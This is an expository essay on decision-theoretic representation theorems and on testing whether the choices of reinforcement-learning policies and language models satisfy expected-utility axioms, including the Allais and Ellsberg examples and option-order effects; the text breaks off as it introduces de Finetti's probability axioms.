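# Testing whether learned agents' choices satisfy the axioms of expected-utility representation theorems

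## Preference orderings, representation theorems and learned agents

A representation theorem in decision theory shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising some numerical quantity. In the classic theorems, that quantity is expected utility, the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one such theorem in 1947 for choices with known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) proved another in which the probabilities are also derived from the agent's preferences. Savage mainly wanted to use the axioms to check and correct his own decisions, but he accepted that they could also be read as predictions about how people or animals behave. Economists and psychologists later tested whether people's choices satisfy them.

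Researchers now run similar tests on learned agents, which are systems whose choices result from training, such as a reinforcement-learning policy or a large language model. Part of the appeal, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out, is that checking an axiom requires only the model's answers to made-up choice problems, so nobody has to supply the correct answers. A model can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function. "Prefers" here refers only to what the agent chooses, and the proofs do not depend on what goes on inside it.

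### States, acts and a bet on the weather

Suppose an agent must choose among bets on tomorrow's weather, which will be exactly one of rain, cloud or sun. These three possibilities are the states. An event is a set of states, so "no sun" is the event containing rain and cloud. An outcome, which Savage calls a "consequence", is what the agent ends up with, here a sum of money. An act assigns an outcome to every state. The table gives five acts, with payoffs in dollars.

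| Act | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain bet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun bet | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No-sun bet | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No-rain bet | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sure 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Savage identifies an act with its row in such a table, so two acts with identical rows are the same act. If the agent does not know what an act would yield in some state, the list of states is too coarse. For example, if a bookmaker might refuse to pay out a bet on rain, the list should replace "rain" with "rain, and he pays" and "rain, and he does not pay".

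A lottery, unlike an act, includes the probability of each outcome, such as "100 dollars with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing". The rain bet is not a lottery, because nobody has told the agent how likely rain is.

A preference ordering ranks options by the relation "at least as good as", written ≽, without assigning them numbers. It is complete (for any two options f and g, either f ≽ g or g ≽ f) and transitive (if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h). The agent is indifferent between f and g when f ≽ g and g ≽ f, and strictly prefers f when only f ≽ g holds. An agent might rank the five acts, from best to worst, as no-sun bet, no-rain bet, sure 40, rain bet, sun bet. Representation theorems give conditions under which a ranking like this, extended to a far larger set of options, matches a ranking by expected utility for some probability and utility.

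### When the probabilities are given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over lotteries. Write pL + (1−p)N for the compound lottery that gives lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some p at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1−p)N.
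- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p above 0. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone.

The existence part of the theorem is that an ordering satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least as high as under M. The uniqueness part is that any other function that represents the ordering in this way has the form au + b, where a > 0.

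The weather payoffs show how the proof constructs u. Suppose the agent prefers 100 dollars to 40 and 40 to nothing, and set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. Continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure 40 and a chance p of 100. If p is 0.5, then u(40) = 0.5. Independence allows us to replace a 40 in any lottery with a 0.5 chance of 100, so every lottery over the three sums is equivalent to a single chance of winning 100, and the agent chooses the lottery with the larger chance. A lottery that pays 40 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 0.4.

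The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The value u(40) = 0.5 therefore means nothing by itself, but we can meaningfully say that u rises as much from 0 to 40 as it does from 40 to 100.

### When the probabilities come from the preferences

Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe von Neumann and Morgenstern as starting from objective probability and arriving at subjective utility. Savage started from a preference ordering over acts and imposed seven postulates on it, without assuming either probability or utility.

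| Postulate | In plain words |
|---|---|
| P1, ordering | The agent ranks every pair of acts, ties included, and the ranking is transitive. |
| P2, sure-thing principle | If two acts agree outside some event, changing the outcomes they share there, in the same way for both, does not alter how the agent ranks them. |
| P3, state-independence | The agent ranks two outcomes the same way whether it gets them for certain or only on some event that matters to it. |
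| P4, independence of beliefs from tastes | Which of two events the agent would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. |
| P5, non-triviality | The agent strictly prefers some outcome to some other. |
| P6, small-event continuity | For any strict preference and any outcome, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting that outcome on any one of them, in either act, leaves the preference standing. |
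| P7, strong dominance | If the agent does not prefer an act to any of the outcomes that a second act yields on an event, it does not prefer the first act to the second given that event, and likewise with the preferences reversed. |

The weather table illustrates P2. The rain bet and the sun bet both pay nothing under cloud. Raising that shared payoff to 100 turns them into the no-sun bet and the no-rain bet, respectively. Cloud makes no difference within either pair, so under P2 an agent that prefers the rain bet to the sun bet must also prefer the no-sun bet to the no-rain bet. P2 also gives a meaning to "f is at least as good as g given event B", the phrase on which P7 relies. It means that the agent ranks f at least as high as g once the two acts are changed to agree outside B, and it doesn't matter which payoffs they share there.

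P3 requires outcomes to be described so that preferences between them don't depend on the state. An umbrella is worth more in rain than in sun, so "receives an umbrella" would break the postulate. Savage considered a similar case, a choice between a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic that might or might not be near water. He denied that possessing either one is an outcome. For him, the outcomes are things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket.

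*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) omits P7 because the axiom matters only for acts with infinitely many different outcomes.

#### From staking a prize to a ranking of events

P4 separates beliefs from desires. Savage illustrates this with a man holding two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter asks him to pick an egg, offers him a dollar if that egg is good, and promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If he bets on the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Without the promised exchange, he would have another interest in which egg was good, and the bet would no longer isolate his opinion.

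In general, take two outcomes x and y such that the agent prefers x. A bet on event A pays x if A happens and y if it does not. Define A as at least as probable as B, for this agent, when it finds the bet on A at least as good as the bet on B. An agent that takes the rain bet over the sun bet thus ranks rain above sun, and by P4 it would do the same for a prize of 5 dollars. The definition fits what an expected-utility maximiser would do. Such an agent finds the bet on A at least as good when

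$$P(A)u(x) + (1-P(A))u(y) \ge P(B)u(x) + (1-P(B))u(y),$$

which rearranges to $(P(A)-P(B))(u(x)-u(y)) \ge 0$. Since u(x) is greater than u(y), the inequality holds exactly when P(A) is at least as large as P(B). The size of the prize drops out.

P1 to P5 make this ranking of events what Savage calls a qualitative probability. The ranking is complete and transitive, it puts no event below the impossible one, and adding the same third event to two events never changes their order if it overlaps neither. P1 to P5 do not guarantee numerical probabilities, but adding P6 does, because it makes the states divisible without end. Savage argues for P6 by saying that someone who would rather bet on rain than on sun could toss a coin so many times that he would still rather bet on rain than on "sun, or this particular sequence of heads and tails", whichever sequence one names. Such sequences can also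 be used to measure the agent's probabilities. If the agent treats all 1,024 sequences of ten tosses as equally probable, and ranks rain above any 409 of them together but below any 410, its probability for rain lies between 0.399 and 0.401. More tosses can make this interval as narrow as one likes.

#### The theorem

In Pawitan and Lee's statement of Savage's theorem, an ordering of acts satisfies P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability measure P on events and a bounded utility function u on outcomes such that f ≽ g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g. The expected utility of an act with finitely many outcomes is the sum of P(E)u(x) over its outcomes x, where E is the event on which the act yields x. P is finitely additive, which means that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, though this need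 not hold for an infinite sequence of such events. For any event and any fraction between 0 and 1, some part of the event has that fraction of its probability.

The theorem establishes uniqueness as well as existence. P is unique, and u is again unique up to the choice of zero and unit, as *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) sets out.

The uniqueness of P depends heavily on P6, as the weather bets show. If P(rain) = 0.4, P(cloud) = 0.4, P(sun) = 0.2 and u(40) = 0.5, then the no-sun bet is worth 0.8, the no-rain bet 0.6, the sure 40 0.5, the rain bet 0.4 and the sun bet 0.2, which is the ranking given earlier. But probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.2 produce the same ranking. With three states and no coin, these preferences don't determine a unique P.

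The Anscombe–Aumann framework of 1963 lies between the two theorems. In it, an act assigns each state a lottery with stated probabilities, such as "if it rains, a 50% chance of 100 dollars". Because these acts can be mixed in any proportion, the proof of a unique probability and an essentially unique utility is much simpler, and finitely many states are enough.

### What counts as an observed preference

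A reinforcement-learning policy is a rule that takes in the agent's current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. It contains no list of preferences, but an experimenter can build a situation in which each action amounts to an act. For example, one door gives a reward if a simulated day turns out rainy, and another gives a reward if it turns out sunny. The experimenter treats the agent's choice of door, rather than the reward used in training, as the observed preference, because training may have produced choices that fit some other objective.

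Savage treats a whole plan, including all its later moves, as one decision. On that reading, a trained policy is a single choice from the enormous set of policies the agent could have followed, and the observer learns which policy the agent ranks first but not how it ranks the rest. Savage knew this problem from experiments on people. Suppose a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. Once he has chosen the swim and is entitled to it, nobody can usefully ask him about the other two. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that the experimenter have the man rank all three, draw two at random, and give him whichever of those two he ranked higher. With a learned agent, the experimenter can more simply restore the same trained system to the same starting point and offer it only the shower and the beer.

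Experimenters usually test a language model by describing two bets, asking it to pick one, and recording its answer. Savage distinguished three ways to find out which of two events a person considers more probable: asking directly, watching the person stake a real prize, and asking what the person would do in a given situation. He distrusted the direct question because the answer might have no bearing on anything else the person does. He considered the hypothetical question a compromise between economy and rigour for empirical work. A language model that picks a bet when nobody will pay it anything is answering a hypothetical question. When it acts through software tools and its pick changes what happens next, the evidence is closer to a real stake.

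A model can answer questions in different roles, so it is also unclear what counts as the agent. Andrews recommends fixing one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because a model's answers in different roles may not need to agree.

Records of this kind do not meet the theorems' assumptions because they contain only finitely many choices, the choices vary, and some may not express a preference.

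An experimenter can observe far fewer choices than Savage's postulates cover. Three states and three possible payoffs already allow 27 acts and 351 pairs of acts. With ten states there are 59,049 acts and about 1.7 billion pairs, and P6 requires infinitely many states. Savage thought it reasonable to suppose that an ideally rational agent could compare any two acts, however few it would ever face, but an experimenter sees only the choices the agent does face. A finite record of choices can contradict some of the postulates but not others. Andrews notes, for example, that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. Economists have therefore proved separate theorems for finite data.

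Variation in choices is a problem because Savage's preference relation either holds between two acts or does not. A language model that samples its answers, or a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, may choose the rain bet seven times in ten and the sun bet the other three. If every run counts as a strict preference, the recorded preferences contradict each other on a single question. If only the majority choice counts, the analyst discards the seven-to-three split, which might have shown how close in value the two bets are for this agent.

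An agent can make a choice without having a preference. Savage conceded that when a person regards two acts as equivalent, his choice between them is uninformative. He suggested adding a small bonus to one act in every state and checking whether the choice follows the bonus. He admitted that this begs the question to some extent, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. He also considered dropping completeness, so that some pairs of acts would have no ranking. He guessed that this would be unproductive but granted that only a serious attempt could settle the matter. A forced choice, which requires the agent to pick one of the listed options, hides the difficulty because it always produces an answer. A model that always named the first bet in the question would produce a complete record of choices without having any preference about the weather bets.

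## Which axioms a finite set of choices can contradict

A finite record of choices can contradict an axiom only if the axiom forbids some finite pattern of choices. Several of Savage's postulates forbid such patterns. P6 instead asserts that a fine enough division of the states exists, and failing to find one does not show that none exists. Some axioms hold for every expected-utility maximiser, so if an agent violates one of them, no probabilities and utilities fit its preferences. Other axioms are assumed only to prove the theorem, and an agent can violate them while still maximising expected utility.

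### Necessary and structural axioms

A necessary axiom is one that follows from the representation. P2, the sure-thing principle, is an example. Let c be the payoff that the rain bet and the sun bet share under cloud. The rain bet has the higher expected utility when

$$P(\text{rain})u(100) + P(\text{cloud})u(c) + P(\text{sun})u(0) > P(\text{rain})u(0) + P(\text{cloud})u(c) + P(\text{sun})u(100).$$

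The cloud term is on both sides and cancels, so c makes no difference. An agent whose ranking changes with c cannot be maximising expected utility, whatever its probabilities and utilities. Abdellaoui and Wakker point out that P1 to P5 are all necessary, meaning that every expected-utility maximiser satisfies them. P5 is necessary only because they exclude constant utility functions by convention. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes violates P5, but a constant utility function would represent it.

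A structural axiom makes the set of options rich enough for the proof, but the representation does not require it. P6 combines a structural condition with a necessary one. Abdellaoui and Wakker extract two weaker conditions from P6 and use them to prove the theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes. The first, an Archimedean condition, rules out any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive, equally likely events that all matter to the agent. This is necessary because infinitely many events with the same positive probability would have a total probability above 1. The second, solvability, is structural. Suppose the agent prefers g to f, but would prefer f if f's payoff on some event B rose from one outcome to a better one. Solvability requires that B have a part on which raising the payoff, and leaving the rest of f unchanged, makes the agent indifferent between the two acts.

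The agent from the weather example violates solvability. It assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to rain, cloud and sun, and has u(40) = 0.5. It prefers a sure 40 dollars to nothing, and a sure 100 dollars to the sure 40. Solvability therefore requires an event such that 100 dollars on that event is as good as the sure 40. That event would need a probability of 0.5, but the events in this example have probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agent maximises expected utility by construction, and it breaks the axiom only because there are too few states.

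### How many choices it takes

The table below treats each recorded choice as a strict preference. This is a substantial assumption, because the theory permits either choice when two options tie for the highest expected utility (Helzner, 2026, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*). If a choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives, an agent that is indifferent between all options could produce any record, so no record could refute any of the axioms.

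| Axiom | Necessary? | Fewest strict choices that contradict it | What would verify it for all acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, completeness | Yes | None, if the agent must always pick | No finite record |
| P1, transitivity | Yes | 3 | No finite record |
| P2, sure-thing principle | Yes | 2 | No finite record |
| P3, state-independence | Yes | 2 | No finite record |
| P4, beliefs independent of tastes | Yes | 4, or 2 if the ranking of the prizes is already known | No finite record |
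| P5, non-triviality | Yes, if utility may not be constant | None | 1 strict choice |
| P6, small-event continuity | In part | None by itself | No finite record |
| P7, strong dominance | Yes | 3 | No finite record |

An agent contradicts transitivity if it chooses the rain bet over the sun bet, the sun bet over the sure 40, and the sure 40 over the rain bet. If the experimenter skips some pairs, a longer cycle of choices can also contradict transitivity. Forced choices cannot contradict completeness, because they never show that a ranking is missing.

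A finite record of choices can verify transitivity for a small set of acts, but not for all acts. With three states and three payoffs there are 27 acts, and 351 pairwise choices are enough to check all 2,925 triples. When an experimenter samples from a larger set, the result depends on which triples are sampled. Most agents will rank 100 dollars above 40 and 40 above nothing, and will then also rank 100 above nothing, so even a thousand triples like that are weak evidence of transitivity. Triples of acts with nearly equal value are more likely to expose a violation, but an unreliable chooser is also most likely to produce a cycle by accident on these triples.

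An agent violates P2 if it prefers the rain bet to the sun bet and the no-rain bet to the no-sun bet. On the same grid of 27 acts, P2 restricts the 243 pairs whose two acts pay the same in at least one state. These pairs fall into 63 groups, and the pairs in a group differ only in the shared payoffs. An agent satisfies P2 on this grid if, within each group, it chooses the same way in every pair. P2 doesn't directly restrict the other 108 pairs.

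Two choices can contradict P3. Suppose an agent prefers a sure umbrella to a sure sunhat, but prefers "a sunhat if it is sunny, otherwise nothing" to "an umbrella if it is sunny, otherwise nothing". P3 applies only to events that matter to the agent, and the second choice shows that sunshine matters.

Contradicting P4 takes four choices. Suppose an agent would rather win 100 dollars if it rains than if it is sunny, but would rather win a holiday if it is sunny than if it rains. These two choices contradict P4 only if the agent prefers each prize to what it gets when it loses, and the experimenter needs one more choice per prize to establish that.

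P5 is the only postulate that a finite record can verify, because it requires only one strict preference between two outcomes. An agent that seems indifferent between every pair of outcomes tested so far could still rank an untested outcome above or below the others. If there are only finitely many outcomes, an experimenter could refute P5 by checking them all, but would need to observe indifference, which a forced choice does not reveal.

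Under P6, for every strict preference between two acts and every outcome, the states can be divided into finitely many pieces so that changing either act to that outcome on any one piece leaves the preference standing. Finitely many choices can't verify this, because it covers every strict preference. They can refute it only if the experiment's list of states is finite, because otherwise a finer division may always work. Suppose there are only three states and the agent prefers a sure 100 to a sure 0. By P6, we can change 100 to 0 on a piece containing the first state, and the agent will still strictly prefer the changed act to a sure 0. P6 then applies to the changed act, so we can repeat the step on a piece containing a state that still pays 100. After at most three steps, the agent would strictly prefer a sure 0 to itself, which is impossible. A single strict preference therefore refutes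 P6 on any finite list of states. Since every agent with a strict preference would fail, the failure reflects the finite list and doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

Three choices can contradict P7. An agent does so if it prefers both a sure 100 and a sure 40 to some act f, but prefers f to an act that pays 100 in rain and 40 otherwise. However, those preferences already violate P1 to P3 taken together. P7 adds to the other postulates only for acts with infinitely many outcomes, and no experiment can cover the choices among those acts.

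### Acts that the agent may never face

P3 and P4 both rely on a ranking of outcomes. Savage derives this ranking from constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) points out that an agent can generally carry out only some of the acts in the theory.

Constant acts are easy to arrange when the outcomes are sums of money, as with the sure 40. They become a problem when the experimenter follows Savage's advice and describes outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on the state. For example, replacing "receives an umbrella" with "walks home dry through the rain" stops preferences about the umbrella from violating P3. But a constant act would then have to deliver a dry walk through the rain even on a sunny day, which is impossible, so the experimenter can't offer the choices that could have tested P3.

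*Great Expectations. Part I*, a paper on generalised expected utility, calls Savage's assumption about the available acts rather strong but acknowledges that his theorem needs it. An experimenter can describe an impossible act to a language model and record an answer, but it is unclear what the answer measures, because no real decision could confirm it. For a reinforcement-learning policy, the experimenter can build a door that gives the same reward in all simulated weathers, but if such a door never appeared in training, the policy's choice there may be a poor guide to how it ranks rewards elsewhere.

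Using money or points as outcomes avoids impossible acts but does not guarantee that the outcomes have the same value in every state. P3 requires only that the agent rank them in the same order in every state. If every dollar were worth twice as much to the agent when it rained, P3 would still hold, and the agent would choose exactly as if dollars were worth the same in any weather and it considered rain more likely than it actually does.

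### Whether structural axioms have empirical content

Measurement theorists have disputed for decades the natural view that structural axioms are harmless because observations can neither confirm nor contradict them. *On the empirical status of axioms in theories of fundamental measurement* (Fagot, Adams and Robinson, 1970) began the systematic study of this question, and *On the Empirical Status of Measurement Axioms* (Adams) later extended it to theories of subjective probability.

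Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, agrees that continuity has no empirical content by itself, but argues that it can acquire some in combination with other axioms. He credits Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky with explaining this difficulty in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

His example concerns options with three attributes. A scientist wants to know whether an agent values them additively, which means that each level of each attribute has a number and the agent ranks options by the sum. Expected utility is the special case in which the attributes are the payoffs in different states and each number is a probability times a utility. According to the theorem that Wakker discusses, an ordering with at least three attributes that matter has a continuous additive representation exactly when it is complete, transitive, continuous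 and independent. Independence, a more general form of P2, means that when two options have the same levels of some attributes, those levels do not affect how the agent ranks the two options.

The scientist observes how the agent ranks 27 options, with each attribute set at −1, 0 or 1. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it contains no violation of independence. With the third attribute fixed at 0, it includes these three comparisons of the first two attributes:

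- (−1, 0) is exactly as good as (0, −1).
- (1, −1) is exactly as good as (−1, 1).
- (1, 0) is strictly better than (0, 1).

Suppose that functions V₁ and V₂ gave the values of the two attributes. The first two comparisons would then imply

$$V_1(-1) + V_2(0) = V_1(0) + V_2(-1),$$
$$V_1(1) + V_2(-1) = V_1(-1) + V_2(1).$$

Adding the equations and cancelling common terms leaves V₁(1) + V₂(0) = V₁(0) + V₂(1). The agent should therefore be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it strictly prefers (1, 0), so no additive representation fits its choices.

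Yet the record contradicts only the combination of the theorem's axioms, not any single axiom. Even continuity could hold, because one can construct a continuous ordering of all possible options that agrees with the observed ordering of the 27. The record also doesn't favour continuity over the other axioms, so a scientist's conclusion depends on which axioms they already trust. If they are confident that the agent's full ordering is complete, transitive and independent, they must conclude that it is not continuous. If they are confident of continuity, they must conclude that the agent violates another axiom somewhere among the untested options, and should look for the violation there.

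If the attributes were payoffs in three states, this record would violate P4. The agent would rather gain 1 in the first state than in the second, but would be indifferent about which of the two states it avoided a loss of 1 in. How much empirical content a structural axiom adds therefore depends on the other axioms used with it. It bothers Wakker that the exact empirical meaning of such axioms is usually unclear. He prefers to replace continuity with solvability and an Archimedean axiom, because at least the Archimedean axiom is purely technical in the settings he studies. He also cites an example from Louis Narens in which an Archimedean axiom does add empirical content.

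Another option is to strengthen the necessary axioms until the structural one has no empirical content. The three comparisons above violate a cancellation axiom. Such an axiom applies to several comparisons in which every attribute level appears as often on the left as on the right. It forbids the agent from weakly preferring every left-hand option to its right-hand counterpart while strictly preferring at least one. Wakker reports that Fuhrken and Richter made continuity purely technical by requiring every cancellation axiom, which results in an infinite list of axioms. Abdellaoui and Wakker note that theories of expected utility may also need infinite sequences of axioms once they drop richness conditions such as solvability.

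With a finite record, an experimenter can avoid the structural axioms and test whether any expected-utility representation fits the observed choices by solving a finite set of inequalities. This test is stricter than checking a few axioms one at a time. For beliefs, for example, a ranking of events on five states can satisfy the usual axioms and still fit no probability measure. If no representation fits, however, the experimenter learns little about where the agent's choices went wrong, whereas a run of P2 violations that all involve one kind of payoff suggests what to examine next.

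### The Ellsberg urn and the Allais choices

The best-known violations of expected utility in people need only two choices each. Daniel Ellsberg described one of them in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people choose "red" in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. In both cases, they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know.

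These are the weather bets again, with red for rain, yellow for cloud and black for sun. The two bets in each pair have the same payoff on yellow, and raising that payoff from 0 to 100 reverses the choice, so the pattern contradicts P2. The first choice implies P(red) > P(black). The second implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). The contradiction does not depend on knowing that a third of the balls are red. It does require both choices, because either alone would fit expected utility. A person who thought there were fewer than 30 black balls would choose red in the first case, and one who thought there were more than 30 would choose "black or yellow" in the second.

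Maurice Allais published the other example in 1953, and Savage later rewrote it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. The table gives the prizes in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because D offers five times the money for nearly the same chance of winning. But A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

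No utility function can accommodate the pattern either. With equally likely tickets, preferring A to B implies

$$0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

once the shared term for tickets 12 to 100 has cancelled. Preferring D to C implies the same inequality in the opposite direction.

Savage at first had the Allais preferences. After writing out the tickets, he decided that his preference for D over C had been a mistake and reversed it. An experimenter who tests a learned agent reports its first answers, and would need a separate experiment to find out whether the agent would revise them on seeing the table.

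### Levi's diagnosis

Helzner points out that the Allais pattern need not violate independence, the axiom that corresponds to P2 when the probabilities are given, although people usually describe it as a violation. Isaac Levi accounted for the pattern in 1986 by relaxing the assumption that the agent can compare any two options, while keeping independence.

In Levi's theory, an agent's probabilities and utilities may be indeterminate, meaning that it has sets of permissible probability measures and utility functions rather than one of each. An option remains eligible if it maximises expected utility under at least one permissible combination. When several options remain, the agent may choose among them by some other consideration, such as how bad the worst result could be.

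The Allais choices are an example. Set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and suppose the agent has not settled how good 5 million would be, so that every value of u(5) from 1.05 to 1.2 is permissible. If u(5) is below 1.1, A has higher expected utility than B, and C has higher expected utility than D. Above 1.1, both rankings reverse. Each permissible utility function obeys independence, but together they don't rule out either gamble in either pair. The agent can choose A over B because A cannot leave it with nothing. C and D can both leave it with nothing, so that reason doesn't favor either, and the agent may choose D for the larger prize.

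The Ellsberg choices have a similar explanation, with indeterminate probabilities in place of indeterminate utilities. If the agent treats every share of black balls from none to two thirds as permissible, it can't rule out either bet in either pair. It can then compare the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. In the first pair, this is a third for red and zero for black. In the second, it is two thirds for "black or yellow" and a third for "red or yellow". An agent that picks the bet with the higher minimum chooses the Ellsberg pattern, although every probability measure it treats as permissible obeys P2.

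On this diagnosis, the agent chose A without preferring it to B, and the experimenter was wrong to record the choice as a preference. Forced choices can never contradict completeness alone. The data here refute completeness and P2 jointly, but don't show which one to give up. Wakker's example with 27 options likewise refutes continuity and its accompanying axioms jointly.

More pairwise choices of the same kind would not help much because, as Helzner observes, Levi's theory does not reduce to a relation between pairs of options. To tell a missing preference from a violation of P2, an experimenter has to ask further questions, such as whether a small bonus always tips the choice. Helzner's own method, which estimates how closely an agent's choices track expected utility, cannot tell the two apart either. It accepts menus of any size, but it assumes that the agent gives every option a single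 value, so it does not cover Levi's theory. Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Ellsberg-style urns among the tasks. He does not offer the result as a test for aversion to unknown odds, because the model he fitted assumes expected utility plus noise.

### Redescribing the outcomes

One can change the description of the outcomes instead of giving up an axiom. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices violate transitivity if each option is the same outcome in both pairs that contain it. But if "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" are different outcomes, and likewise for B and C, then there are six outcomes and each appears in only one choice. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three chosen outcomes and 0 to the three rejected ones fits all three choices.

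Redescribing the outcomes just as easily stops the Allais and Ellsberg patterns from violating P2. In the Allais case, getting nothing from gamble B means having given up a certain million, and someone might regret that more than getting nothing from gamble D. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" counts as a separate outcome, B and D no longer have the same result on ticket 1, so P2 no longer applies to the two pairs.

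Some redescriptions are clearly legitimate. John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. Maurice can reasonably say that a quiet day at home differs from a day at home after refusing a climb.

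If every redescription of this kind is allowed, though, the axioms exclude nothing. Broome therefore proposes that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to have a preference between them. Cowardice may be such a difference, but B's presence on the menu is not unless it changes something worth caring about. James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), takes the Humean position that reason does not tell agents what to care about. He distinguishes outcomes by the agent's own concerns, reasonable or not.

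To apply Broome's constraint to a learned agent, the experimenter must judge what it is rational to care about, which the agent's choices cannot establish. Dreier's constraint requires evidence that the agent cares about the feature in question, and if the only evidence is the cycle that the feature is meant to explain, the explanation is empty. The experimenter cannot always test for such a preference directly by offering a choice. For example, Maurice may prefer a day at home without having refused a climb to a day at home after refusing one, but no menu can offer him both. Broome calls such preferences non-practical. They resemble the impossible constant acts because in both cases a finer description creates comparisons that the theory requires but no choice can reveal.

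Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any agent can be redescribed as maximising expected utility. In his construction, the outcomes are complete histories of the world, including everything the agent does. A history has a utility of 1 if every action the agent takes in it is the one it would in fact have taken, and 0 otherwise. The agent always obtains a utility of 1, so it maximises expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that rewards exactly that twitching. Shah concludes that merely having a utility function of this kind does not make a system goal-directed.

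His construction is correct, and it means that no choices can refute the bare claim that an agent maximises the expected utility of something. A tester has to claim more. If the tester specifies before the experiment that the outcomes are sums of money, so that 40 dollars is the same outcome whichever bet the agent turned down to get it, three choices can again contradict transitivity. But these choices show only that at least one of the test's assumptions is false, and the description of the outcomes is now one of them, along with the axioms. Anyone who wants to keep the axioms can still say that the description was wrong. To be worth taking seriously, though, the new description should predict choices that the tester has not yet observed. If an agent chose gamble A because it would regret ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million, the same regret should count against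 any other gamble that could leave it with nothing when a guaranteed million is on offer.

### The order of the options in a prompt

Language models give a simple example of the problem. Suppose a model picks the rain bet when the prompt lists it first, and the sun bet when the prompt lists that one first. If the outcomes are sums of money, the two answers contradict each other. If "100 dollars from the bet listed first" counts as a separate outcome, the answers are consistent, and the model maximises a utility function that assigns extra utility to being listed first. Under Broome's constraint, this second description is hard to defend, because a bet's position in a list gives no reason to prefer it. Under Dreier's, the description could be acceptable if the model also pursued first-listed options in other settings.

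The order in which a question lists the options can hide a violation of transitivity as well as produce one. A model that always picks the first option listed will choose in a cycle if the tester asks about A and B, then B and C, then C and A. If the last question had listed A before C, the model's choices would have formed a transitive ranking.

The effect can extend to a whole experiment. Suppose a tester generates the 27 acts from payoffs of 100, 40 and 0, lists them from highest to lowest payoff for rain, breaks ties by the payoff for cloud and then for sun, and in every pair puts the act that comes earlier in the list first. The same model's 351 answers will contain no cycle and no violation of P2, P3 or P4. They will also have an exact expected-utility representation, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three payoffs and probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13 for rain, cloud and sun.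 The tester would report that the model prefers larger payoffs and assigns rain a probability of about 69%, though it would have given the same answers if the prompts had contained no payoffs.

Asking every question in both orders exposes this, but it takes 702 questions instead of 351. The model's two choices would then contradict each other on every pair, provided the tester decided beforehand that a bet's place in the list is not part of its outcome.

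## When a finite ranking of events fits a probability measure

Once a tester has controlled for the order of the options, the agent's choices between bets may yield a usable ranking of events by probability. Savage needed endlessly divisible events to turn such a ranking into a unique probability measure. With finitely many events, the tester can still check whether at least one measure fits the ranking. A measure fits if it gives higher-ranked events higher probabilities and equally ranked events equal probabilities.

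### De Finetti's axioms and a ranking that no measure fits

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed five axioms for the relation "at least as probable as", written ≽, on the events that one can form from a finite list of states. Completeness and transitivity are the same as for acts, with events in their place. The other three are:

- Non-negativity: every event is at least as probable as the impossible event.
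- Non-triviality: the certain event is more probable than the impossible event.
- Additivity: if C overlaps neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when "A or C" ≽ "B or C".

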